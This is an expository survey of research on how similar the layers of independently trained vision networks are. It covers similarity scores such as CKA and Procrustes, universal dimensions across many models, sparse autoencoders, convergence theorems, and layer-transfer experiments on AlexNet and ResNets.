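AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was least consistent in fc6, the first layer after the convolutions, at 62%, and recovered to 84% in the layer before the output. The convolutional layers were therefore all above 62%. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, a study of visual cortex, cites a value above 0.95 for the third layer from the same results. In AlexNet's conv3, Li and colleagues had found no partner above 0.5 for 63% of the units. The two experiments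 used different versions of AlexNet and different images, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Two networks can arrange the images in almost the same way while dividing the responses among their units quite differently.

When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each class and compared only the distances between the ten averages, consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 88%, twice the 44% for single images. When they compared only distances between images of the same class, consistency fell with depth about as much as it had when they compared all the images. The late layers of different copies therefore arrange the classes fairly similarly relative to one another, but differ much more in which photographs of a dog they represent as alike. Classification training does little to reduce this difference, since it only requires the network to separate dogs from everything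 else.

The size of the decline depends heavily on the distance measure, and also on how the network is trained. In the last layer, consistency was 44% with correlation distance and 74% with Euclidean distance, which is also sensitive to how strongly the layer responds overall. When Mehrer and colleagues trained with dropout, switching off a random 60% of the units at each step, consistency rose from 44% to 65%. All the distance measures they tried showed a considerable decline, so the decline is more certain than its exact size.

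### Three kinds of alignment

A single score doesn't reveal what kind of difference separates two layers. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, addressed this by fitting three maps of increasing flexibility to the same pairs of layers. In each case they looked for the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\|X_j-MX_i\|^2$$

where $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the responses of the two networks. The strictest version allows $M$ only to reorder the units. The second allows any rotation or reflection, as in the Procrustes distance, and the third allows any linear map. The score is the correlation between the mapped responses and the actual ones, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation, so a flexible map gains nothing by fitting noise. For layers of unequal width, soft matching replaces the reordering.

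The experiments compared pairs of 18- and 50-layer ResNets and 16- and 19-layer VGGs trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, with a different seed for each member of a pair. Alignment was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth, whether the units were matched by a linear map, a rotation or a reordering. Linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, and reordering scored clearly lower than both. Rotation therefore removes most of the difference between two seeds that a linear map can remove, and also allowing stretching or shearing adds little.

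The scores for reordering were still higher than expected if the choice of axes were arbitrary. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to one network's responses and matching the units again. The rotation preserves all distances and destroys only the correspondence between units. The table gives the lowest and highest score among each network's layers.

| Network | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, rotated | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, rotated |
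|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | 0.25–0.75 | 0.22–0.69 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 0.25–0.83 | 0.24–0.83 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG, 16 layers | 0.28–0.77 | 0.24–0.66 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 0.27–0.76 | 0.23–0.68 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Rotation lowered the score in nearly every layer. Kapoor and colleagues report drops of up to 202%, which must mean that the original score was about three times the rotated one. They conclude that convolutional networks converge on particular axes, so that individual units correspond across seeds. The comparison supports this, but the rotated scores are also high, so a large part of each original score is not evidence that units match. A reordering score of 0.75 in an early layer is not evidence of matching detectors if the rotated units score 0.6 or more. The evidence is clearest on ImageNet, where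 the gap between original and rotated scores is wider than on CIFAR-100 for most of the networks.

Vision transformers showed no such preference, since rotating their units left the score about the same. In language models, alignment between seeds stayed high at every depth, so the decline isn't a general property of neural networks. In convolutional networks, the decline doesn't depend on labels, since two ResNets trained on ImageNet without labels, using a method called MoCo, showed the same decline.

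### Alignment during training

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the Procrustes comparison after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training images). The pairs had reached nearly all their eventual alignment by the end of the first epoch, when accuracy was still far from its final level. Alignment in the earliest layers hardly changed, and in some cases fell slightly. Comparing partly trained networks with fully trained ones showed the same pattern.

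This early convergence counts against the idea that networks become alike because a hard task has few good solutions. If that were the reason, alignment should keep growing as the solutions improve. Kapoor and colleagues instead attribute the convergence to the statistics of the images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training. However, they didn't measure when the networks converged within the first epoch, which contains more than a million labelled images, so the labels could have contributed. The MoCo pair also did most of its converging in the first epoch, which is better evidence that labels aren't necessary.

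Mehrer and colleagues followed the last layer of All-CNN-C through training. Consistency was high after the first epoch and then fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. Kapoor and colleagues later saw a plateau rather than a decline, perhaps because the two studies used different scores and networks. Neither result suggests that further training makes the late layers of two networks more alike.

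### Images unlike the training set

Kapoor and colleagues also showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, outlines, inverted colours, added noise, and photographs with the texture of one object on the shape of another. Early layers stayed about as well aligned as on ordinary photographs. Late layers were less well aligned, especially on the sets the networks classified poorly. Alignment on a set of images was only weakly related to accuracy on it in the first convolutional layer, but the relationship strengthened steadily with depth.

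Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which any picture contains, and that later layers detect features specific to the task. Their data fit this, but a less interesting explanation also fits the early-layer result. If an early layer's output is close to a linear function of the pixels, two such layers will be easy to align on any images, even noise, whether or not their kernels are general. The late-layer result is harder to dismiss. Two networks that agree on photographs of dogs can evidently disagree on silhouettes of dogs, so a similarity score for a late layer holds only for the kind of image used to compute it.

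### Similar steps in different models

The comparisons so far are mostly between copies of one design. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) asked whether quite different models pass through the same intermediate stages. They compared ConvNeXt, the depthwise network described earlier, with three transformers: ViT, DINOv2 and iGPT. ViT learned to classify images, as ConvNeXt did, while DINOv2 learned without labels and iGPT learned to predict an image pixel by pixel.

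Their score, information imbalance, uses only nearest neighbours. For each of $N$ images, one finds the nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and looks up its rank among the neighbours in layer $B$:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\bigl\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\bigr\rangle$$

With 10,000 images, an average rank of 100 gives a score of 0.02, and a random order gives about 1. Lower scores mean more similar layers. Unlike the other scores, this one depends on which layer is used to predict the other, so it can show that layer A predicts layer B's neighbours better than B predicts A's.

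Layers at the same relative depth generally predicted each other best, early with early and late with late, but the differences were large. The late layers of DINOv2 were the hardest to predict, with values above 0.4 from every other model and up to 0.92 from an early layer of iGPT. Yet a late layer of DINOv2 predicted ViT's layers at 0.4 or better. DINOv2's late layers therefore seem to retain information that the other models have lost or never had.

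Mahaut and Baroni traced part of this to simple image properties. They grouped images by amount of edges, warmth of colour and roughness of texture, and counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours were in the same group. In early layers the share was above 48% for all four models, compared with 15% expected by chance. It fell markedly in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but not in those of DINOv2 or iGPT. Neighbours became more alike in meaning with depth, except in iGPT, where this similarity peaked in the middle layers and then declined, as one might expect of a model whose final task is to produce pixels.

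What later layers do with early features thus appears to depend on the training objective. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier comparison that supports this, in which networks trained with and without labels had very similar middle layers but different final ones. However, Mahaut and Baroni's main comparison can't separate the effects of objective, architecture and size, because all three vary together.

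ConvNeXt was also the only model whose layers didn't change gradually. Its imbalance, measured against a middle layer, went from about 0.2 to 0.3 and back below 0.2 over three successive layers. The accuracy of small classifiers trained on each layer to recognise a single class also jumped between high and low, which Mahaut and Baroni interpret as layers specialising in different classes. ImageNet's validation set contains only 50 images per class, and they held out a tenth of it for testing, so a few images could cause jumps of this size. The small test set can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same test gave smoother curves for iGPT and ViT. ConvNeXts trained with other objectives were smoother too. Matching single layers by relative depth across models is therefore riskier for the ConvNeXt family than for the transformers.

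### Other explanations for the decline

All these networks are given the same images. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar responses in an early layer whatever its kernels are, which raises any score based on distances. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two scrambled copies of an 18-layer ResNet by adding random noise to its weights, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 images. CKA was 0.99 for the scrambled copies, but only 0.95 for a trained ResNet and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

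Their correction subtracts the part of each layer's similarity matrix that the pixels predict:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

where $K=XX^\top$, $K_0$ is the same matrix computed from the pixels, and $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple of $K_0$ that fits $K$ best. Applying CKA to the corrected matrices gave 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect.

They then compared one ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, block by block, and counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In each cell, the first number is the count when the random networks were made by adding noise, and the second is the count when they were made by shuffling the weights.

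| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% |
| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Early layers therefore share something learned in training, not just the input. The correction extends the detectable agreement from two or three blocks to four. There is almost no detectable agreement in the second half, but the networks had learned different classes from different images, so this doesn't imply that two seeds of one network would also disagree there. Cui and colleagues add that subtracting a multiple of the pixel similarity may not be enough in deep layers, whose relation to the pixels is less simple.

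None of the other studies removes the influence of the pixels, which may be especially strong in the study by Kapoor and colleagues. To save computation, they recorded only the central position of each channel. In the first layer of a VGG, the output there depends on a single 3×3 patch. As noted earlier, even random kernels preserve this patch before ReLU, so a linear map could align two such layers almost perfectly whatever their kernels. In deep layers, the central output depends on much or all of the image. Some of the decline under linear maps therefore comes from the method, but we can't tell from this how much.

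Untrained networks are the natural baseline. Kapoor and colleagues included them as epoch 0 and found the early layers already well aligned, which they attributed to the nearly linear relation between these layers and the pixels. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones. This shows that training changes the layers, but the fairer baseline for the similarity between two trained networks is the similarity between two untrained ones, which they examined separately. Mehrer and colleagues reported consistency only from the first epoch onwards, so it is unclear how much of the near-perfect agreement they found in the first layer existed before training.

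Width affects the scores in two ways. Scores like CCA fail when units outnumber images, which happens easily in convolutional layers if every position counts as a separate unit. Kornblith and colleagues also varied the number of channels and found that CKA between seeds rose towards 1 as networks became wider, with early layers needing fewer channels than later ones to reach that level. VGGs and ResNets get wider with depth, so width alone should raise the scores of their later layers and can't explain the decline. In All-CNN-C, layers have 96 or 192 channels until the ninth, which has ten and produced the 44%. Consistency was already falling before that layer, but its narrowness may partly explain the lowest value.

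The remaining problem is that a few directions can dominate a score. If $u_i$ are the directions of the first layer's responses and $\lambda_i$ their variances, up to a common factor, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same for the second, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Suppose that each layer has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1, and that the two layers share only the first direction. CKA is then 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, the Procrustes similarity is 100/199, or 0.50, and the average CCA correlation is 0.01. All three values are correct, but a reader who saw only the CKA would conclude that the layers are practically identical, while a reader who saw only the CCA would conclude that they are unrelated.

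Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained from different seeds shared mainly their high-variance directions, and that the shared directions were far fewer than the units. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This fits Mehrer and colleagues' finding that late layers agree more on the arrangement of the classes than on single images. But Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA within each class and got values close to those for all images together, so the agreement can't consist only of the separation between classes.

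SVCCA removes the weakest directions and counts the rest equally. This keeps strong directions from dominating but gives minor ones too much weight. Information imbalance uses ranks, but strong directions still determine which neighbour is nearest. The random rotation in the study by Kapoor and colleagues is a proper control only for the reordering score, because it scrambles the units but keeps the dominant directions. Dominant directions could also explain why the rotated scores are so high. If most of a layer's variance lies along one direction, such as overall brightness, nearly every rotated unit will contain some of it and will correlate with units in the other network that do too.

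## Which response patterns recur across many vision models

A pairwise score such as CKA measures how similar two layers are overall, but it doesn't show which response patterns they share, or whether a pattern found in both also appears in a third network. Some researchers therefore split each layer into dimensions, each of which assigns one number to every image, and look for each dimension in many other networks. A dimension may be a single unit, but it is usually a weighted sum of many, so it can recur in networks whose units don't match.

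### Predicting one dimension from other networks

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored more than 200,000 dimensions in this way. They kept only each channel's largest response to an image, discarding where in the image it occurred, and then ran principal component analysis on each layer's responses to 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes. The components are uncorrelated, so a pattern shared by several units counts only once.

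Next, they tried to predict each component $d$ from every other network $m$, using 872 further photographs. The predictor was a linear regression on the units of all the sampled layers of $m$ together. They fitted it to four fifths of the photographs, correlated its predictions with the actual values on the remaining fifth, and averaged over the five possible splits to get $r_{d,m}$. The universality score is the median over the $M$ other networks:

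$$\text{universality}_d=\mathrm{median}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,M})$$

A dimension that nearly every other network contains scores close to 1. A low score is harder to interpret. Because the score is a median, a dimension that 7 of 19 other networks predict perfectly and 12 don't predict at all scores 0, although it recurs in more than a third of them. A low score can also mean that the relationship isn't linear, or that about 700 photographs were too few to find it. Chen and Bonner also suggest that the dimension may be left over from the random starting weights, or that the network may have learned something specific to it.

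They used four sets of networks and scored each network only against others in its set. The last two columns compare the scores with brain recordings, as explained below.

| What varies | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation with brain similarity | Same, controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 ResNets with 18 layers | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
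| Training task | 9 ResNets with 50 layers | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random seed, no training | 20 ResNets with 18 layers | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

MLP-Mixers combine information from different parts of an image with fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. In all three trained sets, most dimensions scored near 0 and a small minority scored close to 1. These universal dimensions were usually among the components with the highest variance, which fits what Kornblith and colleagues found for pairs of networks. But some of a layer's ten highest-variance components scored as low as components with much less variance.

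To compare the networks with people, Chen and Bonner used brain scans of eight volunteers who had viewed the same 872 photographs. They predicted each network dimension from the activity in a volunteer's visual cortex and averaged the correlations. More universal dimensions also tended to be more similar to the brain. Part of this relationship comes from variance, since it weakens considerably after controlling for a component's rank. Still, when they reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its similarity to the brain, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), rose slightly.

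A high universality score is not enough to show that networks have learned the same thing, because the untrained networks also had dimensions with high scores. Those scores must come from the photographs and the architecture. The high-scoring dimensions of untrained networks resembled brain activity much less than the universal dimensions of trained networks did. In the layer before the output, they mostly reflected coarse gradients of brightness, whereas those of trained networks grouped photographs of people, food, animals or sports.

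### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models, which they class as 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids. The convolutional group includes AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ConvNeXt and many ResNets. Of the ResNets, 25 come from one project, Taskonomy, which trained the same 50-layer design on different visual tasks. The group also includes gMLP and gMixer, although these are closer to the MLP-Mixers.

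Their method starts from similarities between images. For each model, they took the responses $z_i$ of the penultimate layer, the one before the output, to 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. They computed a similarity for every pair of photographs and then looked for a table $W$ of non-negative numbers, with a row for each photograph and 50 columns, that reproduces these similarities:

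$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk}$$

Each column is a dimension. Suppose we have four photographs, two of dogs and two of cars, and the model treats photographs of the same kind as identical and the two kinds as unrelated. The columns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) then reproduce the similarities exactly. Because negative numbers aren't allowed, one column can't cancel another, and each tends to correspond to a group of images. Rotating the model's units would leave the distances, and therefore $S$, unchanged, so a dimension found by this method can recur across models even if no unit or kernel does.

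To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues matched their dimensions one to one and took the squared cosine of each pair. For example, if (1, 1, 0, 0) is matched with (1, 1, 1, 0), which also groups one of the cars with the dogs, the squared cosine is 0.67. Unrelated dimensions without negative numbers still overlap somewhat, so they shuffled the images 1,000 times and took the value $a$ that only 5% of the shuffled matches exceeded. They then rescaled each squared cosine $s$ to $(s-a)/(1-a)$, or to 0 if this is negative. For $s=0.67$ and $a=0.2$, this gives 0.59. A dimension's universality is the average of these rescaled values over the other 161 models.

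The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorisation of a single model from different starting points, the median agreement was 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only about two thirds of this ceiling. The true ceiling is probably lower, because they didn't retrain the models from new seeds. Some differences that seem specific to a design may just be differences between training runs.

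Volunteers looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Most raters saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped objects by kind, whether or not the objects looked alike. Removing a less universal dimension still worsened the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

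Neither accuracy nor size predicted a model's average universality. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, architecture had no significant effect either, although the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate one. The finding that response patterns recur therefore concerns vision models in general, with convolutional networks as the largest group.

The training task mattered more than one might expect from the headline conclusion that no single design choice accounts for universality. The Taskonomy networks all scored low, but those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored higher than those trained on geometry or simple image processing. This may partly reflect the reference set, since most of the other models had also learned to recognise objects, and few were similar to, for example, a network trained to remove noise.

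Models with higher average universality scores were again more similar to biological vision. They better predicted the activity of neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing ($r=0.74$), and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects ($r=0.76$). Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that had received extra training to match human similarity judgements. Eight of them had higher universality scores than their original versions.

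### What happens with depth

Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier points in all 162 models to check whether these results were specific to the penultimate layer. A depth of 0.1 means a tenth of the way from the input to the penultimate layer. The right-hand column gives the correlation between a dimension's universality and the share of raters who saw a common kind of object or concept in it.

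| Depth | Mean universality | Correlation with semantic content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (early) | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 (middle) | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 (late) | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 (penultimate) | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Average agreement thus changes little over the first half of the network and falls mainly in the second. What the models share also becomes more semantic, and in the late layers it tends to concern kinds of objects. Raters classed only 3% of the early dimensions as purely semantic, compared with 19% in the penultimate layer.

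The decline is an imperfect measure of how much less the models learn in common. Mahner and colleagues point out that they scored each depth against the same depth in the other models, so the four averages refer to different reference sets. A bigger problem is that untrained networks also resemble one another. At the penultimate layer, untrained versions of 79 architectures scored 0.223 against one another, slightly more than the 0.196 of the trained models. The two groups share different things, since the untrained networks scored only 0.047 against the trained ones. But untrained early layers probably agree even more, because they follow the pixels so closely, and in that case some of the 0.377 has nothing to do with learning. We don't know how much, because the comparison with untrained networks covers only the penultimate layer.

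Chen and Bonner had found no strong effect of depth. The distributions of scores looked similar in all the layers they sampled, and even the deepest had highly universal dimensions. Differences in method may explain why Mahner and colleagues got a different result. Chen and Bonner predicted each dimension from all the sampled layers of the other network at once, so they could match a feature in one network's tenth layer to the same feature in another's fifth. A comparison at equal depth can miss that match. Their regression could also combine many units, whereas Mahner and colleagues required a single matching dimension. Patterns in late layers may therefore recur across networks even when the late layers themselves do not correspond.

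Neither result isolates convolutional networks at different depths across a wide range of designs. Mahner and colleagues pooled all 162 models in their depth analysis. Two of Chen and Bonner's sets of trained networks are purely convolutional, but each contains only ResNets of one depth.

### Features learned jointly from several models

Both methods limit the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis can return no more components than a layer has units, and Mahner and colleagues allowed only 50. A network in superposition may represent many more features than that. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* looks for these with a code that several models share. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$, which turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into a short list of active features, and its own decoder $D^{(i)}$, which turns such a list back into activations. Each training step picks one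 model at random, encodes its response to a batch of images, and uses the result to reconstruct the responses of all the models. Training minimises the total error:

$$L=\sum_j\left\|A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\right\|_F$$

Feature 12 in one model has to represent something that helps reconstruct the others, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards. Feature 12 doesn't have to correspond to a single unit in any of the models.

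The experiment used 6,144 features and the final layers of three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text), and a ViT trained to classify images. It included no convolutional networks or earlier layers, so it demonstrates the method but does not provide evidence about convolutional kernels or depth.

One of its measures, firing entropy, shows how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the three models. It is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. A feature could be active equally often in all three models but on entirely different images, so the paper also measured how often all three activate a feature at the same place in the same image. For roughly the 100 most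 important features, this happened in 50% to 80% of the cases where one model activated them.

Evidence is mixed on whether more important features are more widely shared. The correlation between a feature's importance and the number of times it was active in all three models was 0.63, or 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 such cases. Both quantities grow with how often a feature is active at all, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Mahner and colleagues used a measure of importance that is less affected by this problem and found almost no relationship.

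Some features were active in only one model. DINOv2 had features for lines converging on a vanishing point and for scenes tilted to the left or right. SigLIP had one that responded both to star shapes and to the written word "star", as one might expect from a model trained on text.

Between 23% and 38% of the shared features had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained on only one of the models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* interprets the rest as features that joint training can find but separate training misses. They could also lack counterparts because autoencoders are unstable and can learn different features when retrained on the same model. The paper used random vectors as its baseline, but a second autoencoder trained on the same model would be a better one.

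### Why a hard task might force networks to agree

None of these studies explains why independently trained networks should share anything beyond the statistics of their images. One proposed reason is that a hard task has few solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned this idea into theorems about pairs of networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts the responses of one into those of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

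Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. For example, networks A ($V$ and $H$) and C ($V+H$ and $V-H$) are weakly aligned before ReLU. ReLU puts a kink in each unit's response where its input crosses zero, so the next layer can bend only where $V$ or $H$ is zero in A, and only where $V+H$ or $V-H$ is zero in C. No linear map can move or remove a kink, so the next layers of A and C can't be weakly aligned if they use these kinks. Therefore, if two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, the units they use must match one to one.

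A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the given images and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by $m$, the smallest number of used units a layer in a given design needs to solve it. At least $m/d$ of the layer's $d$ units must have a counterpart. For example, if the task requires 80 used units in a layer of 100, at least 80% of the layer's units must have a counterpart.

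According to the second theorem, two networks that are weakly aligned in their last layer and contain no redundant units are also strongly aligned in every earlier layer, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. In its exact form, the theorem predicts complete agreement at every depth, with no transition from general to specific.

Real networks agree only approximately at the output, and a second version of the theorem allows for this. If $e$ is the error in the last layer $s$, the share of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

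$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2d_r}$$

where $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow when one moves back a layer. Take $e=0.3$, $\theta=0.9$ and layers of 100 units. If every $L_\ell$ is 1.5, at least 80% of the units match one layer before the last and 54% two layers before it. Three layers before it, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

When errors grow from the output back toward the input, the theorem guarantees the most agreement near the output and the least near the input. Most comparisons, including that of Kapoor and colleagues, show the opposite pattern. These results don't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum level of agreement, and early layers may agree for other reasons, such as the statistics of images. But they don't support zippering as the explanation. Yamins and Nayebi consider the same results more favourable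 to zippering, because corresponding layers match and the unit-level scores are above chance.

In a comparison of AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds, the networks' responses were much closer to linearly aligned before each ReLU than after it. Alignment fell at every ReLU and rose again in the next layer's weighted sums. This suggests that the networks do use the ReLU's nonlinearity, but that real units are far from the one-to-one match in the exact theorem.

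The most doubtful assumption is probably that no units are redundant. The groups of green-object units that Li and colleagues found in two AlexNets look like redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. They haven't measured $m$ or $L_\ell$ for any real network, but they suggest estimating how many units a task requires by removing units or retraining with narrower layers.

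The rare exceptions could also matter. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing one, but training doesn't draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open. They state their main theorems for ordinary layers and expect the argument to extend to convolutional ones. That step needs its own proof, because convolutional layers repeat the same kernel at every position, and weights with this structure are a vanishingly small subset of all the weights an ordinary layer could have.

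## Moving trained layers into another network

Similarity scores measure how alike two layers are, but not whether one network could work with the other's kernels. One can test this by copying trained layers into a new network and measuring how well it performs, as Yosinski and colleagues did in 2014.

### Two halves of ImageNet

The 1,000 ImageNet classes were split at random into sets A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and a separate AlexNet was trained on each set. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers.

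To test whether the first three layers were general, the researchers copied them from the network trained on A into a new network and froze them, so that further training could not change them. The other five layers started from random weights and learned to classify the images in B. If the resulting network, A3B, does as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general, at least for B. The researchers repeated the test with every number of copied layers from one to seven.

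Lower accuracy could mean that the copied layers are specific to A, but it could also come from separating layers that learned together. In the original network, layer 4 may have come to rely on details of layer 3 that a new layer 4 can't learn to use. Li and colleagues later suspected that this co-adaptation caused their poor matches in AlexNet's middle layers. To measure its effect, Yosinski and colleagues also built a self-transfer control, B3B, which keeps three frozen layers from the network trained on B and trains new layers above them on B. Because the task stays the same, any loss of accuracy must come from splitting the network.

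Subtracting the accuracies then divides the total loss into two parts. If $a_B$ is the accuracy of the original network, and $a_{BnB}$ and $a_{AnB}$ are the accuracies after self-transfer and transfer of $n$ layers,

$$a_B-a_{AnB}=\underbrace{(a_B-a_{BnB})}_{\text{co-adaptation}}+\underbrace{(a_{BnB}-a_{AnB})}_{\text{specificity}}$$

The example below is illustrative. Only the 62.5% in the first row is a real result.

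| Illustrative accuracy | 4 layers copied | 7 layers copied |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Self-transfer | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Transfer | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Loss from co-adaptation | 6 points | 1 point |
| Loss from specificity | 2 points | 7 points |

Both networks lose 8 points, so the two columns would look the same without the control. But in the left column, most of the loss would have occurred even if the task had never changed.

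The subtraction assumes that cutting the network reduces performance as much when the upper layers learn a new task as when they relearn the old one, which the experiment doesn't test. The performance drop in self-transfer is purely a failure of training. The original network had a good set of upper layers, but gradient descent doesn't find one as good when the lower layers are frozen.

### Where the accuracy goes

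The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, and self-transfer of these layers did not reduce accuracy. With three layers copied, accuracy dropped slightly, and with four to seven it dropped more. Self-transfer also reduced accuracy from the third layer on, most at layers 4 and 5, but accuracy had almost recovered by layers 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that co-adaptation causes most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity causes most of it at layers 6 and 7. They suggest that accuracy under self-transfer recovers near the output because one or two layers are easy to relearn.

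For two random halves of ImageNet, this experiment provides only modest evidence that deep kernels are specific to their task. In the convolutional layers, most of the loss in accuracy came from cutting the network. Layers 6 and 7 of AlexNet are fully connected and have no kernels that slide over the image, so their results don't show that convolutional kernels become more specialised with depth, although people often cite the experiment as evidence of this.

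Random halves of ImageNet are also very similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, so each half contains six or seven on average, and features that help recognize cats are useful to both networks. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues separated 551 man-made classes from 449 natural ones. They took most of the assignments from ImageNet's hierarchy and made the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made and strawberries as natural.

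When seven layers were copied between networks trained on the man-made and natural sets, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 between random halves. This difference grew with the number of layers copied. Yosinski and colleagues report no self-transfer control for the man-made and natural sets. The missing control hardly matters at the seventh layer, because only the output layer has to be relearned, so most of the 25 points must reflect specificity. For the middle convolutional layers, we don't know how much of the loss would remain after accounting for a control.

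Even these distant layers worked much better than random ones. With three or more layers of frozen random weights, accuracy was near chance, so at least with these settings, an upper network can't be trained to work on top of just any deep layers.

Fine-tuning the copied layers on B eliminated the loss and, surprisingly, raised accuracy above that of the original network, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points with five or more layers copied. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because self-transfer networks that trained equally long ended 1.4 points lower on average. Starting from layers trained on other images apparently still helped after 450,000 further training steps. This makes the upper layers look less specific, though fine-tuning can change every weight, so the copied kernels can be a good starting point without being the ones the network ends up with.

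### The same test on ResNets

In 2025, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the man-made and natural sets on newer networks. Copying the spatial kernels of a ConvNeXt did not reduce accuracy at any depth, but that could have come from its depthwise design or from modern training. To separate these explanations, they used modern methods to train ResNet-50, which has standard convolutions. They copied layers from the network trained on man-made things, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on natural things. With all 49 convolutional layers frozen, the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy.

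Babaiee and colleagues calculate this percentage by dividing the accuracy after transfer by the accuracy before it, so a fall from 80% to 70% counts as 87.5% retained. Yosinski and colleagues instead subtracted one accuracy from the other. As a ratio, their 8-point loss between random halves is 87% retained. For the man-made and natural sets, a loss of 25 points from a starting accuracy of 60% to 70% would mean about 58% to 64% retained. ResNet-50 therefore lost a smaller share of its accuracy between distant tasks than AlexNet had lost between similar ones.

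ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 kept about as much of their accuracy as ResNet-50, but ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to AlexNet's level. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that shortcuts between layers can't be the main reason for the good results, because the small ResNets have them too. They also conclude that specialisation isn't an inherent property of convolutional networks. If it were, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it, but they show less.

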